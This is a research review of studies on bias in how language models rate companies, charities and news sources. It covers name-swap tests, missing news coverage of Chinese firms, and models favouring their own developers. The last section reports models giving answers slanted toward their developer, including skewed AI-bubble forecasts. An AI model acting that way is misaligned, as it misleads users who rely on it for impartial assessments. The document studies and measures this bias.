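The evidence on founding date is weaker than for any other attribute. No study here tests whether the gaps between a model's ranking and an expert ranking are related to the age of real organizations. Khan and colleagues came closest. They replaced the names of news sources with descriptions of their age and checked whether the models preferred older ones. The results were inconsistent. Models often responded differently to "K years old" than to "established in year Y", although both give the same information.

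This experiment measures how a model responds when a prompt states a source's age. In a ranking of named organizations, by contrast, age can influence the result only through what the model has learned about each one. An old newspaper may rank higher because people have written about it for a century, even if the model gives no weight to age itself. The models could also ignore founding dates in rankings and still respond to them when a prompt mentions them.

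Adding founding years to Yang and Menczer's data would be the easiest way to start. A researcher could then use their expert scores and popularity ranks to compare news outlets of different ages but similar credibility and fame. The result might not hold for charities, where a long history may matter more to donors and to people who write about the organizations.

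## Does the name, or missing information, cause the gap?

A regression on residuals compares different organizations. If American charities have higher residuals than Kenyan ones, the cause may be an unrecorded difference between the two groups rather than their country. A researcher can test whether a detail affects the model's answers by changing only that detail in the prompt. If the answers differ by more than they would between repeated runs of the same prompt, the detail caused the difference.

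A name-swap test changes only the name. Suppose a researcher tells a language model that a charity claimed to have treated 40,000 children but auditors found records for only 12,000, then asks it to rate the charity's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The researcher runs this prompt with a famous charity's name, then with an obscure charity's name, then with no name. The facts are the same each time, so if the famous charity scores 3 and the obscure one 2, the name caused the difference.

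An added-information test keeps each organization's name and gives the model facts it may have lacked, such as those in local news reports. If the gap between two groups of organizations then shrinks, missing information probably caused at least part of it.

Neither design identifies which attribute the model is responding to. A famous name differs from an obscure one in the size, age, country and reputation that the model associates with it. To find out which of these matters, the researcher has to compare the scores of many names, and omitted variables can distort that comparison too. A ranking question also contains little except names, so the model has to rely on them. A name-swap test shows whether the model still relies on the name when it has better evidence.

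### The same sentences with 1,200 names

In a test of this kind, Elbouanani and colleagues inserted the names of 1,200 companies into 4,100 sentences and had 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download, label the results. The labels covered financial risk, the quality of products and services, the severity of legal violations, and whether the sentence was positive or negative about the company. GPT-5.1 wrote each sentence with an X in place of the name, and the wording was meant to determine the right label regardless of the company. For example, a sentence that begins "Multiple executives at X were charged with widespread accounting fraud" should be labeled fraud.

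The researchers score each company in three steps. First, they calculate the expected label from the model's probabilities. For example, if the model gives a 60% probability to "average" quality, worth 3 points, and 40% to "high", worth 4, the expected label is 3.4. Second, they subtract the average for all 1,200 companies in the same sentence and divide by the standard deviation across companies. If the average is 3.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the result is +2. Third, they average these results over sentences, tasks, models, three languages and four prompt formats. Google had the highest average, at +0.82, and the Venezuelan state oil company PDVSA had the lowest, at −0.59.

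The table shows the main differences between groups. Cohen's d expresses a difference in units of standard deviation, and the researchers call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On legal violations, a lower score means the models chose more serious labels.

| Comparison | Average scores | Size of d |
|---|---|---|
| Western companies and those of the Global South | 0.045 and −0.023 | 0.60 |
| Retail and the average company | 0.054 and −0.006 | 0.52 |
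| Pharmaceuticals, property and defence (together) | −0.044 | 0.41 |
| Finance: quality and violations | 0.103 and −0.139 | 1.70 |
| Agriculture: quality and violations | −0.079 and 0.101 | 1.26 |

The largest effects reversed between tasks. The models rated financial companies above average for quality but also attributed more serious violations to them, and did the opposite for agricultural companies. European companies and those listed on a stock exchange also scored high on quality and low on violations. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that prominent companies attract both praise and scrutiny. If so, a study of rank residuals could find a skew toward banks when models are asked which company is best and against them when models are asked which is most law-abiding.

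The sample contains 20 companies for each combination of six regions and ten industries, so the effects of region and industry can be separated. But the researchers did not balance the sample for fame or size. Google, Microsoft, Coca-Cola, LVMH and Toyota received the five highest scores, and the investment study of Qwen models had already found that preferences rise with market value. Western companies' advantage could therefore come partly from being better known.

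The scores also don't show how much a name changes the model's answer in absolute terms, because they are divided by the standard deviation. A company two standard deviations above average scores +2 whether its expected label is 0.2 points higher or 0.002. Accuracy, measured by F1 (where 1 is perfect), gives a better idea of the practical effect. No company's name raised accuracy more than 0.009 above the average, and the largest drop was about 0.04. Replacing all the names with X made no significant difference to accuracy.

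Elbouanani and colleagues warn that the scores may reflect knowledge of the world instead of unfairness. TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima nuclear plant, had one of the lowest scores, and it is sensible to consider its history when a sentence about safety is ambiguous. Some of the sentences may have been ambiguous, because the models' average F1 for companies was only 0.65 even with the best of the four prompt formats. Weak models and fine distinctions, such as "major" and "severe" violations, could also explain the low F1. The artificial sentences did, however, give results similar to those from 383 real financial texts, with correlations between the two sets of company scores of .73 to .95, depending on the model and language.

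Larger models relied on names somewhat more than smaller ones, with an average absolute score of 0.105 compared with 0.076 (d = 0.29). There is weaker evidence that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduces the effect. Tuned models averaged 0.346 and untuned ones 0.432, but the published d is only 0.09, which is negligible on the researchers' own scale. The paper also reports the same two averages, with a d of 0.43, for how much scores vary between languages, so one of the two passages probably contains an error.

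### Company reports with and without the name

*Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto, 2024) reports an earlier test on about 10,000 real annual results announcements by companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Seven models rated the description of each company's performance from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once with the company's name in the prompt and once without it. The difference between the two ratings measures the effect of the name.

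Naming the company changed the rating in 11% to 33% of cases for six of the models. Some of these changes may be noise, since a model can rate the same text differently each time. Running the nameless prompt twice would show how often this happens. The nameless prompt may also have revealed some companies' identities. The paper's example mentions Nissan in the text itself, so unless the researchers removed such mentions, the model could recognize the company without being given its name.

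To find out which companies gained, Nakagawa and colleagues used 20 characteristics from a commercial database, including size, recent share returns and debt. For each characteristic, they subtracted its average among companies whose rating fell from its average among companies whose rating rose, and called the difference the spread. A positive spread for size means that naming the company tended to help larger companies. The table adds a rough standard error, which assumes that the announcements are independent and that the size scores have a standard deviation of 1, as such scores usually do.

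| Model | Ratings raised | Ratings lowered | Size spread | Rough standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,335 | 493 | +0.12 | 0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1,603 | 1,734 | −0.22 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 765 | 902 | +0.07 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 753 | 429 | +0.02 | 0.06 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 840 | 450 | +0.05 | 0.06 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 309 | 1,656 | +0.33 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2-7B | 21 | 31 | +0.63 | 0.28 |

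The paper describes Qwen2-7B as favouring larger companies but gives no significance tests for the spreads. That model has the largest size spread, but it gave usable answers to both prompts for fewer than 1,900 announcements, and the spread depends on the 52 whose ratings changed. Only GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku have spreads more than five standard errors from zero, and those two have opposite signs. Even these spreads are less certain than they look, because the same company can appear in each of the five years of data. In the worst case, the true standard errors would be more than twice as large, and neither spread would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 140 combinations of model and characteristic.

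Nakagawa and colleagues also misread the result for GPT-3.5 when they write that it tends to rate smaller companies negatively. The average size score was −2.02 for companies whose ratings rose when they were named and −1.80 for those whose ratings fell. A lower score means a smaller company, so naming companies tended to help the smaller ones. Nakagawa and colleagues interpret the same pattern correctly for recent share returns, concluding from averages of −0.46 and −0.14 that the model favoured companies with lower returns.

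GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 come from the same developer, but their spreads for size, recent returns and value (how cheap a share is) had opposite signs. A size effect in one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect in another, even one from the same developer.

### Chinese companies and missing news

Cao and colleagues tested whether a model's skew comes from information missing from its training text. They asked the US model ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to assess 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. For each company, each model wrote a short description and forecast the share price and earnings per share for the end of 2024, about six months after the model's stated training cutoff. Both models assessed the same companies, so differences in company quality can't explain a difference between their average forecasts.

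ChatGPT was more optimistic than DeepSeek in all three tasks. Its price forecasts averaged 2.42 yuan higher, a difference equal to 12.5% of the average actual price of 19.28 yuan. The average forecast for the two models together was 20.76 yuan, which implies about 22.0 for ChatGPT and 19.6 for DeepSeek, or about 14% and 1% too high. ChatGPT's typical error for an individual company was also larger than DeepSeek's, by 12% for prices and 68% for earnings.

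The outcomes are a benchmark independent of expert opinion, but they all come from the same market on the same day. If Chinese shares had ended the year 14% higher, ChatGPT's average price forecast would have been about right and DeepSeek's too low. The evidence that the models differ is therefore stronger than the evidence that ChatGPT's price forecasts were generally too high.

To test whether news coverage could explain the difference, Cao and colleagues counted positive and negative articles about each company in Chinese and American media over two years. For each kind of news, they calculated

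$$\text{news gap} = \frac{\text{Chinese articles} - \text{American articles}}{\text{Chinese articles} + \text{American articles}}$$

The gap is 1 if only Chinese media carried such news and 0 if both countries' media published the same number of articles, including none. The table shows how many yuan higher the regressions predict ChatGPT's price forecast to be than DeepSeek's.

| Kind of news | News gap of 0 | News gap of 1 |
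|---|---|---|
| Negative | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| Positive | +4.4 | −0.7 |

ChatGPT was much more optimistic than DeepSeek about companies whose bad news had appeared only in China. For companies whose good news had appeared only in China, this extra optimism disappeared and may have turned into slight pessimism, but the paper gives no standard error for the estimated difference of −0.7. The paper says that the earnings forecast gap also reversed for these companies, but its coefficients imply that the gap only shrank, with ChatGPT's forecasts still 0.30 yuan higher.

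Companies with shares also listed in the United States have to publish more information in English. For them, the difference between the models was 31% smaller for prices and 55% smaller for earnings. This fits the explanation, but these results still compare different companies. Companies that list abroad differ from others in many ways, as do companies that attract different kinds of news.

### What happened when both models received the news

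The experiment gave both models summaries of all the Chinese news about each company and asked them to forecast again. The difference in price forecasts went from +2.42 yuan to −0.80, with a standard error of 0.77 and a 95% confidence interval of about −2.3 to +0.7. ChatGPT's price forecasts were therefore no longer the more optimistic ones, though they may have become somewhat pessimistic. The difference in earnings forecasts fell from 0.40 yuan to 0.02, with a much smaller standard error.

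Almost all of the change came from ChatGPT, which lowered its price forecasts by 3.2 yuan on average. DeepSeek's average changed by only 0.002 yuan, and Cao and colleagues infer that it already had the information in the news. But the standard error was also 0.002, which implies that most of its individual forecasts barely changed either. This is surprising, because even a model with that information might be expected to revise some forecasts when given two years of news. The figures for the tone of the descriptions are also inconsistent. One regression puts the remaining difference at 0.01, while another implies −0.28.

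The new prompt added both information and an instruction to evaluate the company from that information. A better control would use the same instruction with an equally long set of articles containing no new facts about the company. The experiment also can't establish the researchers' claim that the Chinese news must have been absent from ChatGPT's training text, rather than present but poorly learned. They infer this from the difference disappearing completely, but a clear summary in the prompt could override poorly learned information as easily as it could supply missing information.

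Other tests make it less likely that ChatGPT's forecasts are simply more optimistic in general. The two models' forecasts did not differ significantly for 5,844 American companies, or for 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names. For the invented companies, ChatGPT's price forecasts were 0.23 yuan lower, with a standard error of 0.28. The sample is small, but it is enough to rule out a difference as large as the one for real companies. However, the published analysis controls for the invented companies' profits and debts without explaining where those figures came from.

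Asking in Mandarin reduced the difference for real companies by about a third, to 1.5 yuan. Letting both models search the web reduced it to 0.5 yuan, which was still statistically significant. A chatbot with web search may therefore still be somewhat skewed, presumably because it doesn't always find the relevant local reports.

Human forecasts may also have moved in the same direction. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, analysts at American firms became more optimistic about Chinese companies than analysts at Chinese firms, by about 0.4% of the share price. The shift followed the same pattern of news gaps. Cao and colleagues don't know which analysts used AI and treat the evidence as suggestive. If experts adopt a model's errors, comparing the model with those experts will understate its skew.

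### Why the direction is hard to predict

Simple arithmetic shows how the same lack of information can push a ranking either way. Suppose an organization deserves a score equal to its number of good reports, G, minus its number of bad ones, B. The model has read a share p of the good reports and a share q of the bad ones, so its score is pG − qB. Its error is

$$(pG - qB) - (G - B) = (1-q)B - (1-p)G$$

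If a charity has 6 good reports and 10 bad ones in the local press, and a model has read a tenth of each, the model has missed 5.4 good reports and 9 bad ones. The error is 9 − 5.4, or +3.6, so the model rates the charity too high. If the charity had 10 good reports and 6 bad ones, the error would be −3.6. The model has missed the same proportion of the news in both cases and is not biased for or against the country.

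In a regression of rank residuals, the coefficient on country would average such errors over the charities in the sample. Many scandals that only the local press covered would skew the rankings toward the country, while many little-known successes would skew them against it. Researchers rarely know what a model has read, so they can't predict the coefficient's sign or assume that a skew toward Chinese companies will also apply to Indian ones.

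This result is compatible with Western companies' advantage in the name-swap test. That test compared companies within the same models, while the Chinese study compared two models on the same companies. ChatGPT could rate Chinese companies below American ones and still rate them higher than DeepSeek does.

A study of charities could combine the two approaches. The model would first rank the charities by name alone, then again with a summary of local coverage for each. A third ranking would use equally long summaries with no new facts, to show the effect of the longer prompt. If the country coefficient shrinks only when the model receives the local coverage, missing information is a likely cause. The summaries should leave out the evaluators' scores and conclusions so the model can't copy them.

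Name-swap scores could also be useful in the main regression. If the charities whose names raise a model's ratings of identical texts also have high rank residuals, the model probably relies on the same associations in both tasks. The correlation might be modest, because models' direct rankings of news outlets often differed from their choices between stories attributed to those outlets.

### Favouring the company that made the model

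Researchers can change whether a model has been told that a company made it, though they can't change the company's age or country. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) used this to test whether models favour their developers. Its main task gave a model two names and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and asked it to match one of the names to each word. A model with no preference would match about half the words in favour of each name.

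On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o matched at least 90% of the words in favour of GPT over Claude or Gemini. When the researchers gave it the same task through the API, which software uses to access the model, the figure was 51% to 53%. They suspected that the difference came from the website's hidden instructions, which tell the model that it is ChatGPT. When they added one line saying so to the API prompt, the preference returned.

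The preference extended to the developers and followed the identity the researchers assigned. GPT-4o matched 98% of words in favour of OpenAI over Google when told it was ChatGPT, but only 10% when told it was Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash's figure in favour of Google over OpenAI fell from 85% to 44% when it was told it was ChatGPT. Models told they were "Kingo", an invented model, favoured its invented developer, Ramp AI. They could not have had any information about that company, so the assigned identity must have caused the preference.

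The assigned identity also affected evaluations, which are closer to ranking than word matching is. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini to rate job candidates who had praised one model or another, and security software and medical chatbots built on one of them. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the option linked to the assigned identity scored significantly higher, though often by less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. When told that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the GPT-based medical chatbot 4.77 for safety and the Gemini-based one 4.61. When told that it was Gemini, it rated them 4.57 and 5.12. Instructions to be neutral made little difference.

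Newer models can favour their developer even when the prompt doesn't say who developed them. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompts such as a request to summarize the story or advise a customer. Other models scored how favourable each answer was to the company concerned. The analysis accounted for some stories being worse than others and some models being more favourable to every company, then tested whether models were especially favourable to their own developer, using shuffled residuals and Holm's correction.

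| Developer | Extra favour shown to own company | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

A value of 1 would mean the most favourable possible answers about the developer and the least favourable about everyone else. xAI's 0.148 is about 0.6 points on the five-point scoring scale, and OpenAI's 0.036 is about 0.14. For each of the four companies with a significant effect, the newest model showed the least favouritism or tied for the least. Finke and Casper note that this could reflect real improvement, chance, or newer models being better at recognizing tests.

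*Value Leakage* found a partly similar pattern by changing only the company named in a question. A user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly higher probabilities when the company was Google. Some models' answers might have reflected the company's own prospects because the question mentioned an investment, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also favoured Anthropic in a second question, where the company's name was only a tag at the end of a post about AI progress.

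Developer affiliation is therefore worth recording as an attribute when the organizations include AI companies or others with ties to them. For example, a newspaper may have licensed its articles to a developer or sued it, and a charity may receive a developer's grants. The experiments tested only a model's link to its own developer, so any effect of these looser ties is speculative.

With several models, a researcher can estimate the effect of affiliation much more cleanly than that of size or country. Let r be the rank residual that model *m* gives to organization *i*:

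$$r_{im} = a_i + b_m + \theta \times \text{own}_{im} + e_{im}$$

Here "own" is 1 if the organization made the model and 0 otherwise, and θ is the extra favour. The term a covers everything about the organization that affects all the models equally, including its size, its fame and any mistake in its expert ranking. The term b covers differences between the models' average residuals.

Suppose Gemini ranks Google five places higher than the expert ranking predicts, and models from other developers rank it eight places higher on average. If the two sets of models don't differ for other companies, θ is −3. Gemini ranks Google three places lower than the other models do, even though its five-place gap alone would look like favouritism. The example is realistic, since Google had the highest score of all 1,200 companies in the name-swap test, and Google made none of the 16 models.

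The researcher should run this test under the conditions that users encounter. A ranking collected through the API without the product's hidden instructions might not show a preference that appears on the public website, as happened with GPT-4o.
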